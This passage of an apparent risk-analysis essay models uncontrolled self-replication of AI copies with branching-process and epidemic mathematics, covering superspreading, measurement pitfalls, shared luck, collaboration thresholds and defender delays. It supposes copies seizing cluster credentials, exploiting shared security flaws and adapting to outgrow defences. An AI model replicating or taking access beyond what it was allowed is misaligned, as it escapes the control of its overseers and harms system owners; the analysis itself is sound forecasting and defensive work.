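If the variance is infinite, the formula gives a lower limit of zero on the chance of take-off, which is uninformative. *Probabilistic proof for non-survival at criticality* (2022) shows that this chance is positive whenever R is above one, whatever the variance. The proof also caps the number of successors per copy, at a level high enough to keep the capped mean above one. With the cap in place, the formula gives a positive lower limit.

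What infinite variance does destroy is the simple proportion between take-off and R − 1. Suppose that the chance of more than *x* successors falls in proportion to *x*^(−β), a pattern called a power law. The variance is infinite if β is below 2, and the mean is finite only if β is above 1. For β between 1 and 2, *Component structure of the configuration model* finds that close to the threshold the chance of take-off shrinks like

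(R − 1)^(1/(β − 1)).

With β = 1.5, the exponent is 2, so halving R − 1 cuts the chance of take-off to about a quarter. With β = 1.25, the same halving cuts it to about a sixteenth. The same work constructs power-law cases in which no formula that uses only R and the average of X² can approximate the chance of take-off.

The number of computers limits how many successors a copy can make, so the variance is finite. But if that limit is far above any count an experiment could observe, the lineage and the data behave much as if the variance were infinite.

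### Uneven is not the same as heavy-tailed

A negative binomial distribution with a small *k* is very uneven, but it is not heavy-tailed, because the probabilities of large counts decline roughly exponentially. At large counts, each additional successor multiplies the probability by roughly R/(R + *k*), which is 0.95 for R = 2 and *k* = 0.1. With those values, the chance that a copy makes more than a thousand successors is less than one in a billion billion.

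Leskelä and Ngo obtain a heavy tail by drawing the personal rates from a Pareto distribution, a power law often used to model large incomes, instead of a gamma distribution. With a mean of 2 and β = 1.5, about one copy in 58,000 makes more than a thousand successors, and the variance is infinite. Yet *q* is about 0.55, lower than the 0.64 for a negative binomial with *k* = 0.5, whose variance is only 10.

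Extinction depends mostly on how many copies make few or no successors. In this Pareto example, every copy has a personal rate of at least two thirds, and 31% of copies make no successors. In the negative binomial with *k* = 0.1, most personal rates are close to zero, and 74% of copies make none. Heavy-tailed offspring counts therefore don't by themselves imply that most lineages will die out.

A heavy tail raises *q* only when the mean stays fixed. Adding a few enormous counts without changing the mean requires lowering the counts of ordinary copies, and that reduction makes extinction more likely. If the counts of ordinary copies stay the same, adding the same enormous counts raises R and lowers *q*.

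Suppose that copies have Poisson offspring with a mean of 0.5, so every lineage dies out. If one copy in a thousand instead makes 1,500 successors, R rises to about 2 and *q* falls from 1 to 0.998, which leaves a 0.19% chance of take-off. These few prolific copies make take-off possible, but it is still about 400 times less likely than in a Poisson lineage with the same mean. Whether they count as helping or hurting the lineage depends on whether a forecaster compares it with the original lineage or with the Poisson lineage that has a mean of 2.

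### Measuring R when the large counts are rare

That last distribution is very hard to measure. If researchers run fifty copies and count the successors of each, the chance that none of the fifty is a giant is 0.999^50, or 95%. The average will then be close to 0.5, and the researchers will probably report that the system is safely subcritical, although R is 2. In the other 5%, a single giant will bring the average to about 30, which is far too high.

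Researchers would need about 3,000 trials to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one giant, and about 56,000 to estimate R with a standard error of 10%. If they ran fifty trials and saw no giant, the standard error they calculated would be too small, because it is based on the variation in the sample, and a sample without a giant varies very little.

Less extreme distributions can also produce misleading averages. If the number of successors follows a negative binomial distribution with R = 2 and *k* = 0.1, the average of fifty trials falls below one about one time in nine. In those cases, a laboratory would judge a supercritical system to be subcritical.

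When the variance is infinite, the sample average still approaches the true mean, but more slowly. With finite variance, the typical error shrinks in proportion to 1/√*n*, where *n* is the number of trials, so cutting it tenfold takes a hundred times as many trials. For a power law with β between 1 and 2, the error shrinks in proportion to 1/*n*^(1 − 1/β). A tenfold cut then takes a thousand times as many trials with β = 1.5, and a million times as many with β = 1.2.

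The Pareto example shows why. Its largest personal rates are rare but account for much of the mean. The top 2% of rates contribute 27% of R, yet a sample of fifty copies will contain only one copy with such a rate on average. For a sample of a thousand, the rates expected to appear only once still contribute 10% of R, and for a million they contribute 1%. Many samples contain none of these copies and give an estimate that is too low, while a few contain one that is far more productive than usual and give an estimate that is too high.

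Fitting a distribution to the data can help only if the distribution has roughly the right shape. A review of COVID-19 research, *Superspreading, overdispersion and their implications in the SARS-CoV-2 (COVID-19) pandemic*, reports that most studies assumed a negative binomial distribution. It also relays a warning that the wrong choice can distort estimates of the mean and variance, and that the distortion grows as spread becomes more uneven. Researchers can compare several candidates. *Quantifying superspreading for COVID-19 using Poisson mixture distributions* uses a wider family that includes the negative binomial, in which each case has its own Poisson rate. If a sample contains no extremely large counts, though, comparing how well the curves fit will reveal little about how often such counts occur.

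Leaving out unproductive cases causes a different error. *An open-access database of infectious disease transmission trees to explore superspreader epidemiology* estimated *k* with and without the cases that had no recorded onward infections. Without those cases, the estimates of *k* were about ten times higher, and transmission of MERS, Ebola and influenza no longer appeared unusually uneven. An AI incident report that left out copies with no successors would likewise inflate R and make reproduction look more even than it is.

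Investigators can also miss the case that infected the most people. In the 2001 Nipah outbreak in Siliguri, India, the unidentified first patient infected nine people but was not among the original study's 66 cases. Kim and colleagues added this patient, because the omission would have made infections look more evenly distributed across patients than they were.

### What could make AI copies unequal

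Offspring counts can differ because the copies themselves differ or because they have different opportunities to replicate. For COVID-19, differences in opportunity mattered more. *Disentangling the drivers of heterogeneity in SARS-CoV-2 transmission* simulated infections in which the amount of virus in the body, the number of daily contacts, or both varied from person to person. *k* was between 1.5 and 1.9 when only the amount of virus varied, and between 0.11 and 0.74 when only contacts varied. Letting both vary made little difference beyond varying contacts alone.

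Copies of one AI model with the same weights and instructions should differ less in ability than people differ in viral load, so uneven counts are more likely to come from differences in opportunity. Most copies might find one spare machine or none, while a rare copy obtains credentials for a large computing cluster with room for dozens of others. Suppose that one copy in fifty starts 75 others this way and the rest start an average of 0.5. R is again about 2, but only 3.6% of introductions take off. Fifty trials would miss the cluster case 36% of the time. An ordinary laboratory test would always miss it, because researchers do not usually leave a large cluster within reach. If the cluster's network is sealed off, the 75 new systems cannot copy themselves and do not count towards R.

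A security flaw shared by many machines is another possible cause. A copy that finds one could install itself on thousands of computers, while copies that find nothing fail almost everywhere. Unlike a cluster, which fills up, a flaw can remain useful to the next generation, and the copy that found it can pass the method on. Its descendants would then have a higher R than their ancestors, which violates the basic model's assumption that every copy draws from the same offspring distribution. The copies with the method might all be highly productive, and *q* for a lineage started by one of them could be close to zero. An analyst who pooled the counts from before and after the discovery would still find a small *k* and might wrongly conclude that the lineage is fragile.

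## How can copies that average fewer than one successor still cause a large outbreak?

If R is below one and stays there, every lineage eventually dies out. The mean also determines the average *outbreak size*, which is the total number of copies a lineage ever produces, founder included. Generation *n* has R^*n* copies on average, so the average total is

1 + R + R² + R³ + … = 1/(1 − R).

At R = 0.8, an outbreak that starts with one copy averages five copies in total, but an individual outbreak can be much larger and last a long time. With Poisson offspring and R = 0.8, about 4% of lineages are still running in generation 10. At R = 0.99, about 1% are still running after 100 generations, which is more than three months if a generation takes a day.

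Outbreak sizes vary more widely around their average when the offspring count has a higher variance. *Inference of R0 and Transmission Heterogeneity from the Size Distribution of Stuttering Chains* (Blumberg and Lloyd-Smith, 2013) gives the variance of the outbreak size as the offspring variance divided by (1 − R)³, where R is the mean offspring count. At R = 0.8, the average outbreak is five copies whether offspring follow a Poisson distribution or a negative binomial distribution with a dispersion *k* of 0.1, but the standard deviation is 10 copies for the Poisson and 30 for the negative binomial.

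### The distribution of outbreak sizes

Let T be the outbreak size, and let Sₙ be the total number of successors that *n* independent copies make. Then

P(T = *n*) = P(Sₙ = *n* − 1) ÷ *n*.

To see why, put the founder in a queue. At each step, take one copy out of the queue and add its successors. After *n* steps the queue holds 1 + Sₙ − *n* copies. The lineage has exactly *n* copies if the queue becomes empty for the first time at step *n*, so those *n* copies must have made *n* − 1 successors between them. (Every copy except the founder is somebody's successor.)

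That condition is necessary but not sufficient, because the queue might have emptied earlier. With three copies, the counts 2, 0, 0 keep the queue going until the third step, but 0, 2, 0 and 0, 0, 2 both end it at the first. These three sequences are rotations of one another. For any *n* counts that add up to *n* − 1, exactly one of the *n* rotations keeps the queue from emptying early. All the rotations are equally likely, which is why we divide by *n*. *Sesqui-type branching processes* (2017) uses this rotation argument and calls the result the Otter–Dwass formula.

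If each copy has Poisson offspring with mean R, the total for *n* copies is also Poisson, with mean R*n*. The formula then gives the *Borel distribution*, named after the mathematician Émile Borel:

P(T = *n*) = e^(−R*n*) × (R*n*)^(*n* − 1) ÷ *n*!

At R = 0.8, 45% of lineages consist of the founder alone, 16% have two copies and 9% have three. For negative binomial offspring, the total for *n* copies is again negative binomial, with mean R*n* and dispersion *kn*. Miller (2018), in *A primer on the use of probability generating functions in infectious disease* *modeling*, lists the resulting formulas for these and several other distributions. Adding up the probabilities gives the chance that a lineage reaches a given size:

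| Outbreak size (R = 0.8, average size 5) | Poisson offspring | Negative binomial, *k* = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 or more | 55% | 20% |
| 10 or more | 12% | 6% |
| 100 or more | 1 in 700 | 1 in 110 |
| 1,000 or more | 1 in 17 trillion | 1 in 10,000 |

Uneven reproduction makes small outbreaks less common and very large ones far more common. At *k* = 0.1, fewer than 1% of lineages reach 100 copies, but those lineages contain 43% of all copies, compared with about 4% in the Poisson case. With 100 independent introductions at *k* = 0.1, the chance that at least one lineage reaches 100 copies is about 59%, even though none can grow indefinitely.

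### A large outbreak of a weakly spreading disease

Middle East respiratory syndrome (MERS) is a coronavirus disease that people mostly catch from animals and don't easily pass to each other. In May 2015 a traveller brought it to South Korea. According to *Topological dynamics of the 2015 South Korea MERS-CoV spread-on-contact networks*, 186 people in 16 healthcare facilities caught the disease. The traveller and a patient who had shared an emergency room with him were superspreaders.

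Kucharski and Althaus (2015), in *The role of superspreading in Middle East respiratory syndrome coronavirus (MERS-CoV) transmission*, asked whether an outbreak like this should have been a surprise. From the sizes of earlier clusters, they estimated R at 0.47 (95% range 0.29 to 0.80) and *k* at 0.26. They put the chance that one introduction leads to 150 or more cases at 0.04%, but because there were hundreds of introductions on record, they concluded that such clusters were not unexpected.

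Kucharski and Althaus got 0.04% by averaging over the values of R and *k* that fitted the data. A forecaster who used only the best estimates, R = 0.47 and *k* = 0.26, would have got about 1 in 15 million from the hitting-time formula above, understating the chance several thousandfold. At R = 0.8 with the same *k*, the chance is about 0.4%, so almost all of the risk comes from the possibility that R is well above its best estimate.

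Uncertainty about R also affects forecasts for many introductions. If 2,000 introductions each had an independent 0.04% chance, at least one large cluster would occur 55% of the time. Kucharski and Althaus calculated 9.3% because all the introductions share the same unknown R. If R is low, even 2,000 introductions are unlikely to produce a large cluster.

*Middle East Respiratory Syndrome Coronavirus Transmission* cites an R of 8.1 for the South Korean outbreak, against 0.45 for Saudi Arabia overall, and notes that most studies covering several areas or the end of an outbreak find a value below one. Conditions in the Korean hospitals may have raised R. But researchers studied this outbreak closely because it was large, which biases the estimate upwards, just as studying only surviving lineages would.

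### One copy with a very large number of successors

Neither column of the table involves a heavy tail. If the offspring count follows a power law, a single copy can produce most of a large outbreak. Asmussen and Foss (2017), in *Regular Variation in a Fixed-Point Problem for Single- and Multiclass Branching Processes*, prove a general result that covers this case. If X is the offspring count and R is below one, then for large *n*

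P(T > *n*) ≈ P(X > (1 − R)*n*) ÷ (1 − R).

Their informal argument considers two ways in which a lineage can exceed *n* copies:

1. The founder makes a huge number of successors. Each successor's line has 1/(1 − R) copies on average, so the total passes *n* if the founder makes more than about (1 − R)*n*.
2. The founder makes an ordinary number of successors, and one of their lines exceeds *n* by itself. The founder has R successors on average, so the chance of this is about R × P(T > *n*).

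Adding the two gives P(T > *n*) ≈ P(X > (1 − R)*n*) + R × P(T > *n*), and solving for P(T > *n*) gives P(T > *n*) ≈ P(X > (1 − R)*n*) / (1 − R). The average lineage contains 1/(1 − R) copies, and each has one chance to produce more than (1 − R)*n* direct successors.

For a worked case, take the Pareto model from the discussion of heavy tails, with tail exponent β = 1.5, and lower its mean to 0.8. The chance that a copy makes more than *x* successors is then about 0.138 ÷ *x*^1.5 for large *x*. To exceed 1,000 copies, a lineage typically needs one member with more than 200 successors. The formula becomes P(T > *n*) ≈ 7.7 ÷ *n*^1.5, which gives:

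- 1 in 4,100 for more than 1,000 copies
- 1 in 130,000 for more than 10,000 copies
- 1 in 130 million for more than a million copies.

These figures come from an asymptotic formula, which becomes accurate only as *n* grows. At 1,000 copies its estimate is about 10% too high. At 100 copies it gives 1 in 130, but the true chance is nearer 1 in 210.

Each tenfold increase in size makes an outbreak only about 32 times less likely. By contrast, with negative binomial offspring and *k* = 0.1, the chance of reaching 10,000 copies is less than 1 in 500 trillion. Small samples rarely include an extreme case, so they could leave the chance of a very large outbreak almost completely unknown.

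In an outbreak caused by one giant, the number of running copies jumps once and then shrinks. If one copy makes 200 successors, the generation after them has about 160 copies, the next 128, and the next 102. Defenders who wait for several generations of steady growth before they respond would not see any, and most of the damage might come in the first two or three generations. The copy in the earlier example that gains access to a large computing cluster could be such a giant.

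The same pattern holds when new copies keep being introduced. Guo and Hong (2024), in *Precise large deviations for the total population of heavy-tailed subcritical branching process*, study a subcritical population that receives a batch of newcomers in every period. Over *n* periods, the chance that the combined total far exceeds its expected value is proportional to *n* times the chance of one extreme event. That event is one enormous batch of newcomers if batch sizes have the heavier tail, and otherwise one copy with an enormous number of successors. A forecast of the yearly total therefore needs the tail of the distribution of batch sizes as well as that of successors per copy.

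### Just below the threshold

When R is just below one, even lineages with Poisson offspring produce large outbreaks fairly often. At R = 0.99 the average outbreak has 100 copies. About 1 lineage in 14 reaches that size, 1 in 60 reaches 1,000 and 1 in 600 reaches 10,000. The chance of reaching *n* copies at first falls only in proportion to 1/√*n*, so an outbreak a hundred times larger is about ten times less likely. The chance starts to fall exponentially at a size of roughly twice the offspring variance divided by (1 − R)², which is about 40 copies at R = 0.8 and 20,000 at R = 0.99. Halving the gap between R and one makes this size about four times as large.

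The size of an outbreak is weak evidence of whether copies average more or fewer than one successor. If the number of successors per copy follows a Poisson distribution with mean R, 7.1% of lineages reach 100 copies at R = 0.99, compared with 8.9% at R = 1.01. The chances of reaching 1,000 copies are 1.7% and 3.6%, respectively. About 2% of lineages at R = 1.01 would grow without limit, but none at R = 0.99 would.

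More uneven reproduction, meaning a smaller *k*, can make a large outbreak either more or less likely. Kucharski and Althaus found that a smaller *k* makes clusters of 150 or more cases more likely when R is below about 0.9, but less likely when R is close to one. For any R below one, a smaller *k* lowers the chance of reaching modest sizes, because more lineages end with the founder, and raises the chance of reaching the most extreme sizes. The size at which the effect switches depends on R, so a fixed threshold of 150 can fall on either side of it. At R = 0.8, the chance of reaching a given size becomes higher with *k* = 0.1 than with Poisson offspring somewhere between 10 and 100 copies. At R = 0.99, the chance of reaching 100 copies is 2.3% with *k* = 0.1 and 7.1% with Poisson offspring, and the two chances become equal only at around 10,000 copies.

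### Adapting before extinction

Everything so far assumes that R stays below one. In *The role of evolution in the emergence of infectious diseases* (2003), Antia, Regoes and colleagues modeled a pathogen that can evolve during a short chain of infections. An animal virus enters the human population with R below one, and the number of people each case infects follows a Poisson distribution. Each new infection has a small chance μ of carrying an evolved strain with R above one. The original strain is certain to die out, but it might first produce an evolved strain that causes a large outbreak.

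Apply the model to an AI system with R = 0.8, and let each new copy have a 1% chance of a change that raises its own R, and that of its descendants, to 2. An average lineage without changes has five copies, four of them made after the founder. That gives 4 × 1% = 0.04 expected changes per introduction. A changed copy has an 80% chance of starting a line that takes off, so the chance of take-off is about 0.04 × 0.8, or 3.2%. This slightly overcounts lineages in which more than one changed copy succeeds. The exact chance *t* solves

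1 − *t* = e^(−0.8 × (0.99*t* + 0.01 × 0.797)),

where 0.797 is the unrounded take-off chance at R = 2. The answer is 2.9%. With 24 independent introductions, at least one take-off is about as likely as not. More introductions cannot produce take-off if R is fixed below one, but they can if copies improve.

Antia and colleagues found that the chance of emergence rises roughly in proportion to μ. It depends strongly on the R of the original strain and only modestly on the R of the evolved one. The AI example follows the same pattern. If the change raised R to 1,000 instead of 2, the chance of take-off would rise only from 2.9% to 3.5%, because a lineage with R = 2 already takes off most of the time. But if the original R were 0.5 instead of 0.8, the chance would fall to 0.8%, because the average lineage would make only one new copy before dying out and so have fewer opportunities to change.

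Defenders therefore have a reason to keep reducing R after it has fallen below one, and to prevent it from rising again. Antia and colleagues warned that R for monkeypox, although clearly below one in humans, would rise as immunity from smallpox vaccination waned. Even if it stayed below one, they argued, longer chains of infection would give the virus more chances to adapt. Cheaper hardware or weaker monitoring could similarly raise R for AI systems, even if the systems themselves didn't change.

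If take-off requires several changes, it becomes much less likely, but the amount depends on what the intermediate version is like. Antia and colleagues compared three patterns. Their *additive* pattern puts the intermediate's R halfway between the other two, their *jackpot* pattern brings no benefit until the last change, and their *fitness valley* makes the intermediate worse than the original. With R = 0.8 at the start, R = 2 at the end and a 1% chance of each change per new copy, the results are:

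| Route | R of the intermediate version | Chance of take-off per introduction |
|---|---|---|
| One change | None needed | 2.9% |
| Two changes, additive | 1.4 | 1.9% |
| Two changes, jackpot | 0.8 | 0.11% |
| Two changes, fitness valley | 0.5 | 0.03% |

The additive route lowers the chance of take-off only slightly, because the first change already brings R above one. In the jackpot pattern, each further change needed for take-off divides that chance by about 25.

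Viruses change through random mutations, one after another, but an AI system might change its own methods on purpose, and could in principle make two changes together that would be useless or harmful separately. Copies can also pass on what they learn, and in some experiments AI copies did better with notes from earlier ones. A 1% chance per copy is only an illustration, and the biological work doesn't indicate what the figure would be for AI.

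Uneven reproduction lowers the risk in the one-change example. If both versions have *k* = 0.1, the expected number of changes is still 0.04, but a changed copy's line now has an 11% chance of taking off, so the overall chance of a large outbreak falls from 2.9% to 0.4%. This comparison keeps both versions' mean copy numbers fixed, however. Alexander and Day (2010), in *Risk factors for the evolutionary emergence of pathogens*, modelled contact networks separately from the pathogen's ability to spread, and found that the riskiest pattern of contacts depends on how transmissible the pathogen is initially.

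A lineage can look close to extinction before it adapts enough to spread. One simulation in *Epidemic spreading under mutually independent intra- and inter-host pathogen evolution* started a strain at R = 0.25. Infections fell almost to zero before fitter variants pushed R above one and the epidemic returned. The strain mutated 100 times faster than the one in the study's ordinary pandemic scenario, so recovery from such a low R required unusually rapid mutation.

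Some later models add repeated introductions. *Evolution and emergence of novel human infections* simulates failed introductions until an adapted strain emerges. The software package superspreading, in *Pathogen evolution in the emergence of infectious disease outbreaks*, extends the calculation of Antia and colleagues to several initial infections. In both, an infection can still take off after many failures, because each new introduction is another opportunity to adapt.

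### Telling adaptation from luck

After an unusually large outbreak, investigators need to know whether R has risen or the outbreak was just an extreme case at the old R. Blumberg and Lloyd-Smith studied this problem using 125 clusters of monkeypox in the Democratic Republic of Congo between 1980 and 1984, and estimated R at 0.30 and *k* at about 0.33. At those values, there is a 95% chance that 100 outbreaks will all have fewer than 17 cases, and a 99.9% chance that they will all have fewer than 31. They suggested investigating outbreaks above the lower threshold and treating any above the higher one as near-certain evidence that R has increased. Assuming Poisson offspring would have lowered the thresholds to 10 and 16, and ordinary superspreading would then have set off many false alarms.

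They also showed that investigators can estimate R without knowing who infected whom. The best estimate is 1 − 1/(average outbreak size), the same value that complete contact tracing gives. For AI incidents, investigators would only need to count the copies in each lineage, including lineages whose founder made no copies. But the average size of a set of finished outbreaks is finite, so this estimate is always below one, whatever the true R, and cannot by itself show that a system is subcritical.

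The thresholds are reliable only if the assumed offspring distribution is accurate. For 100 lineages with R = 0.8, the 99.9% threshold is about 260 copies with Poisson offspring and about 8,400 in the power-law example with the same mean. An outbreak of 1,000 copies would be almost conclusive evidence of adaptation under the Poisson distribution, but under the power law, about one in 45 sets of 100 lineages would contain an outbreak that large with no change in R.

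## What if the copies share the same luck or help one another?

In the basic model, each copy's fate is independent of the others', but copies of one AI system have the same weaknesses. A patch may therefore stop them all, and a newly found software flaw may help them all. Suppose that every copy makes four successors on average in a good generation and 0.2 in a bad one, and that each generation is equally likely to be good or bad. R then averages 2.1, and the expected number of copies more than doubles every generation, but every such lineage eventually dies out.

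A good generation and a bad one together multiply the population by 4 × 0.2 = 0.8. After ten of each, a typical lineage has 0.8^10, or 11%, of the copies it began with. The mean after twenty generations is 2.1^20, or about 2.8 million copies. More than a third of that mean comes from the case where all twenty generations are good, which has about a one-in-a-million chance but would produce an average of 1.1 trillion copies.

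The outcome would be very different if each copy's conditions were independent of the others', with half the copies in every generation averaging four successors and the other half 0.2. The mean would still be 2.1, but 47% of lineages would avoid extinction if each copy's number of successors followed a Poisson distribution around its average.

### The average of log R

Mathematicians call the shared-luck version a branching process in a random environment. Smith and Wilkinson (1969), in *On Branching Processes in Random Environments*, proved that extinction is certain if the average of log R is zero or below. If the average is above zero, the lineage can survive, provided that generations in which almost no copy reproduces are rare enough. Athreya and Karlin (1971), in *On Branching Processes with Random Environments*, extended the theory to environments in which one generation's conditions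 can depend on conditions in earlier generations.

The negative case has a short proof. Given the conditions in each generation, the expected number of copies in generation *n* is the product R₁ × R₂ × … × Rₙ, and its logarithm is the sum of the factors' logarithms. Over many generations, the average of those logarithms approaches its expected value. If this is negative, the product shrinks towards zero. The chance that any copy is still running can't exceed the expected number of copies, so it shrinks to zero too.

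In the example, the average of ln R is (ln 4 + ln 0.2)/2 = −0.11. The lineage could last only if R in good generations exceeded 5, which would put the average R above 2.6. *Survival in locally and globally changing environments* (Schinazi, 2016) gives a case in which each generation's R is equally likely to be anything between 0 and some maximum. With shared luck, survival is possible only if that maximum exceeds *e*, about 2.72, whereas a maximum above 2 would be enough if R were fixed at its average.

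If every generation has the same fixed chance that one measure stops all the copies, R is sometimes zero and the average of log R is minus infinity. Extinction is then certain, however fast the lineage grows before that happens.

Such a lineage can still grow large before it dies out. In the example with R at 4 or 0.2, about one history in 17 has at least 14 good generations among the first 20. In those histories, the lineage averages at least 17,000 copies in generation 20.

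When copies share the same conditions, having many of them also protects a lineage less than the formula *q*^*n* for independent lines implies. In *Geometric‐Mean Fitness Does Not Correspond to Long‐Term Survival Probability*, Okabe, Yoshimura and Ito (2025) simulated populations that started with 100 individuals. The average number of offspring was 0.76 in about a third of generations and 1.16 in the rest. About 75% of the populations survived for 100 generations. If each individual had drawn its own conditions, more than 99% would have survived.

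The average of log R determines whether long-run survival is possible, but not how likely a lineage is to last for a given time. When Okabe and colleagues held that average fixed at a negative value and made growth more variable, more populations were still alive at generation 100, even though all would eventually die out.

Spreading copies across environments that change independently can save a lineage from extinction. Suppose there are two kinds of computer system, whose good and bad generations occur independently, and every copy divides its successors evenly between them. The population is multiplied by 4 when both systems have a good generation, by 2.1 when one does, and by 0.2 when neither does. The average of log R rises from −0.11 to 0.32, so survival becomes possible, though the mean of R is still 2.1. A forecaster therefore needs to know how many copies a single patch would affect.

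Luck helps even more when it passes from parent to offspring without affecting the rest of the population. In another of Schinazi's models, a new copy usually inherits its parent's R but occasionally draws a new one at random. If changes are rare enough, the population can survive whenever some possible values of R are above one, even if their average is far below one. This resembles the earlier case of a copy that finds a security flaw and passes the method to its descendants.

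### Agents that work together

Copies can also change each other's chances by cooperating. The earlier formula for R came from the baseline case of Crawley and Tanaka's October 2026 model, in which each agent tries alone. In the main version, all *N* agents make one joint attempt per period. It succeeds with probability p(*N*), and a success adds κ new agents for each existing one. If μ is the fraction of agents lost per period (*m* in the earlier formula) and τ is the length of a period, the population changes at the rate

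τ d*N*/d*t* = *N* × (κp(*N*) − μ).

The population grows when p(*N*) is above μ/κ and declines when it is below. If p did not depend on *N*, the population's size would make no difference to whether it grew. Crawley and Tanaka argue that p should rise with *N*. They treat an attempt as a search through a tree of possible actions, in which each further level solves a fixed share of the remaining cases but multiplies the number of paths to check. If a larger group can check proportionally more paths, then

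1 − p(*N*) = (1 − p_ref) × (*N*/*N*_ref)^(−β),

where p_ref is the success rate of a group of a tested size *N*_ref. The exponent β is the *collaboration gain*. Each doubling of the population multiplies the chance of failure by 2^(−β). Setting p(*N*) equal to μ/κ gives the critical population:

*N*_crit = *N*_ref × ((1 − p_ref)/(1 − μ/κ))^(1/β).

Ecologists call this kind of threshold a strong Allee effect, after the zoologist Warder Clyde Allee, who found in 1932 that goldfish survived longer in groups than alone.

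In Crawley and Tanaka's illustration, a laboratory tests groups of up to 16 agents. The largest group succeeds 10% of the time, a population needs a 20% success rate to grow, and β is 0.035. The laboratory would see only declining populations, but a population above about 463 would grow. R, or κp/μ, is 0.5 for 16 agents, 1 for 463 and 1.4 for 10,000. Even a correct measurement of R for 16 agents would therefore underestimate R for a large deployment of the same software.

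If copies help one another, it also matters whether they are released together. In the basic model, 500 separate releases of one copy have the same chance of all dying out as one release of 500 copies. With a threshold of 463 copies, the single large release would start above the threshold, while each separate release would start far below it.

The threshold is very sensitive to the collaboration gain:

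| Collaboration gain β | Critical population |
|---|---|
| 0.0175 (half) | about 13,400 |
| 0.035 | about 463 |
| 0.07 (double) | about 86 |

Nobody has measured β for the task of adding agents. The nearest evidence Crawley and Tanaka found is OpenAI's published results for groups of 1, 4 and 16 agents running GPT-5.6 Sol. On a test of exploiting known software vulnerabilities, the fitted gain was between 0.025 and 0.069, depending on how much reasoning the agents did. With the other numbers in the illustration unchanged, the critical population would be between 88 and about 1,800. On a web-search test, the gain was between 0.113 and 0.328, and the critical population would be 45 or below. Each fit uses only three data points, and Crawley and Tanaka warn that many other curves would fit them and give very different predictions for large populations.

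Small errors in the tested success rate also change the threshold substantially. If the true success rate for a group of 16 agents is 12%, the threshold is about 244, and if it is 8%, the threshold is about 868. Measuring a 10% success rate with a standard error of two percentage points takes 225 trials of the whole group.

The threshold might not exist. If agents have to report through a shared channel with limited capacity, adding more of them eventually stops helping. In Crawley and Tanaka's example of such a bottleneck, the threshold rises from 463 to about 550, but if the gain β is below about 0.026, populations of every size decline. Halving β to 0.0175 would therefore remove the threshold, whereas without the bottleneck it would raise the threshold to 13,400.

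### When an attempt succeeds or fails for everyone

The growth equation gives only the mean population. But in this model a joint attempt succeeds or fails for all the agents together. This is an extreme form of shared luck, so the average of log growth matters too.

Take μ = 0.4 and κ = 2, which give the same required success rate of 20% as in the illustration, and hold p at 0.25. After a success the population is multiplied by 1 + 2 − 0.4 = 2.6, and after a failure by 0.6. The mean growth factor is

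0.25 × 2.6 + 0.75 × 0.6 = 1.1,

so the expected population grows by 10% a period. The average log growth is

0.25 × ln 2.6 + 0.75 × ln 0.6 = −0.14,

so a typical population shrinks by about 13% a period. Starting from 1,000 agents, the mean after twenty periods is about 6,700, but the median is 56.

These figures hold only while p stays near 0.25, because p rises with population in Crawley and Tanaka's model. With the numbers in their illustration, p is 0.25 at about 2,900 agents. Average log growth becomes positive only when p exceeds about 0.35, which happens at about 163,000 agents. Between 463 and 163,000 agents, the expected population grows but the typical one shrinks. The 163,000 figure depends on μ and κ separately, whereas the threshold of 463 depends only on their ratio.

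Shared luck also makes it easier for a small population to grow past the threshold of 463. With the same μ and κ, a group of 16 agents has about a 1 in 2,600 chance of succeeding in each of its first four attempts, which would bring it to about 730. If agents succeeded or failed independently at the same rates, growing from 16 to 463 would be practically impossible. So a population below 463 isn't necessarily safe, and exceeding 463 doesn't make it likely to take off.

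Ecologists have found similarly blurred thresholds when they add chance to Allee models. *Pushed beyond the brink* (2014) combines a threshold with shared environmental luck, and the chance of extinction falls gradually from near one for very small starting populations to near zero for very large ones. *Colonization of a territory by a stochastic population* (2015) adds a small, steady flow of newcomers. The population stays below the threshold for a long time, until a rare fluctuation pushes it above, and then grows almost predictably. A series of small AI releases could follow the same course if their copies found one another and worked together.

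How much luck agents share depends partly on how they organise. If 2,900 agents split into ten groups that made separate attempts, good and bad luck would partly cancel out. But each group of 290 would be below the threshold of 463 agents, so the expected population would decline. In this model, larger groups have a higher success rate, but the population then depends on fewer independent attempts.

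### Limited hardware and reacting defenders

R also changes when copies run out of machines. Hamza, Jagers and Klebaner (2014), in *On the Establishment, Persistence, and Inevitable Extinction of Populations*, describe a simple case in which each individual either splits into two or dies, and splitting becomes less likely as the habitat fills. The mean number of offspring is

R = 2 ÷ (1 + *N*/capacity),

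which is almost 2 in an empty habitat and exactly 1 at capacity. If a lineage starts with one copy and there is room for a million, its average path is roughly as follows:

| Generation | Copies | R |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 2.00 |
| 10 | 1,023 | 2.00 |
| 18 | 208,000 | 1.66 |
| 20 | 512,000 | 1.32 |
| 22 | 807,000 | 1.11 |
| 25 | 971,000 | 1.01 |

A forecaster who measured R in generation 10 and assumed it would stay the same would predict about 34 million copies in generation 25. An investigator who measured it in generation 25 would find a value close to one and might wrongly infer that the system had always spread slowly. A thousand times as much hardware capacity delays saturation by only about ten generations.

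Limited hardware hardly affects the chance of early extinction, because a small lineage has plenty of room. Hamza and colleagues use the standard extinction probability for this stage. They bound the chance of reaching a given fraction of capacity by applying the lower limit on take-off described earlier, with the mean and variance copies would have at that fraction. The basic model can therefore be right about take-off while badly overstating the eventual number of copies.

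Defenders also lower R when they react to a growing population. Their patches usually stay in place, so R can remain below one even after most copies have gone, whereas under a hardware limit R rises again as the population falls and frees machines. Suppose a lineage has R = 2, and defenders notice it at 1,000 copies but take three generations to respond, by which time it has 8,000 running copies. If the response cuts R to 0.5, the lineage will make about another 8,000 copies before it dies out. Each additional generation of delay doubles both numbers.

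Crawley and Tanaka note that their equation could include both effects by letting κ fall as machines become scarce and μ rise as larger populations attract attention. Overcrowding alone can also limit growth. In one of their examples, where agents get in each other's way in large groups, the population grows only when it is between about 761 and 2,610 agents. Larger populations shrink towards 2,610, and those below 761 decline.

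Assuming a constant infection rate can mislead, as it did for the Code Red worm, which spread between web servers in July 2001. A model with this assumption implied that the worm had reached almost every vulnerable server online by 19:00 UTC on 19 July. Zou, Gong and Towsley (2002), in *Code Red Worm Propagation Modeling and Analysis*, estimated about 60% after allowing for users' countermeasures and the network congestion the worm caused. Their model also explained why the worm's scanning fell over the following hours, which the constant-rate model could not.

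### Lasting without growing

Once a lineage fills the available hardware, R stays near one because each lost copy makes room for a replacement. In the basic model, an R of one leads to certain extinction, usually fairly soon. A population limited by hardware is much more durable, because R rises above one whenever the population falls and drops below one whenever it exceeds what the hardware can support.

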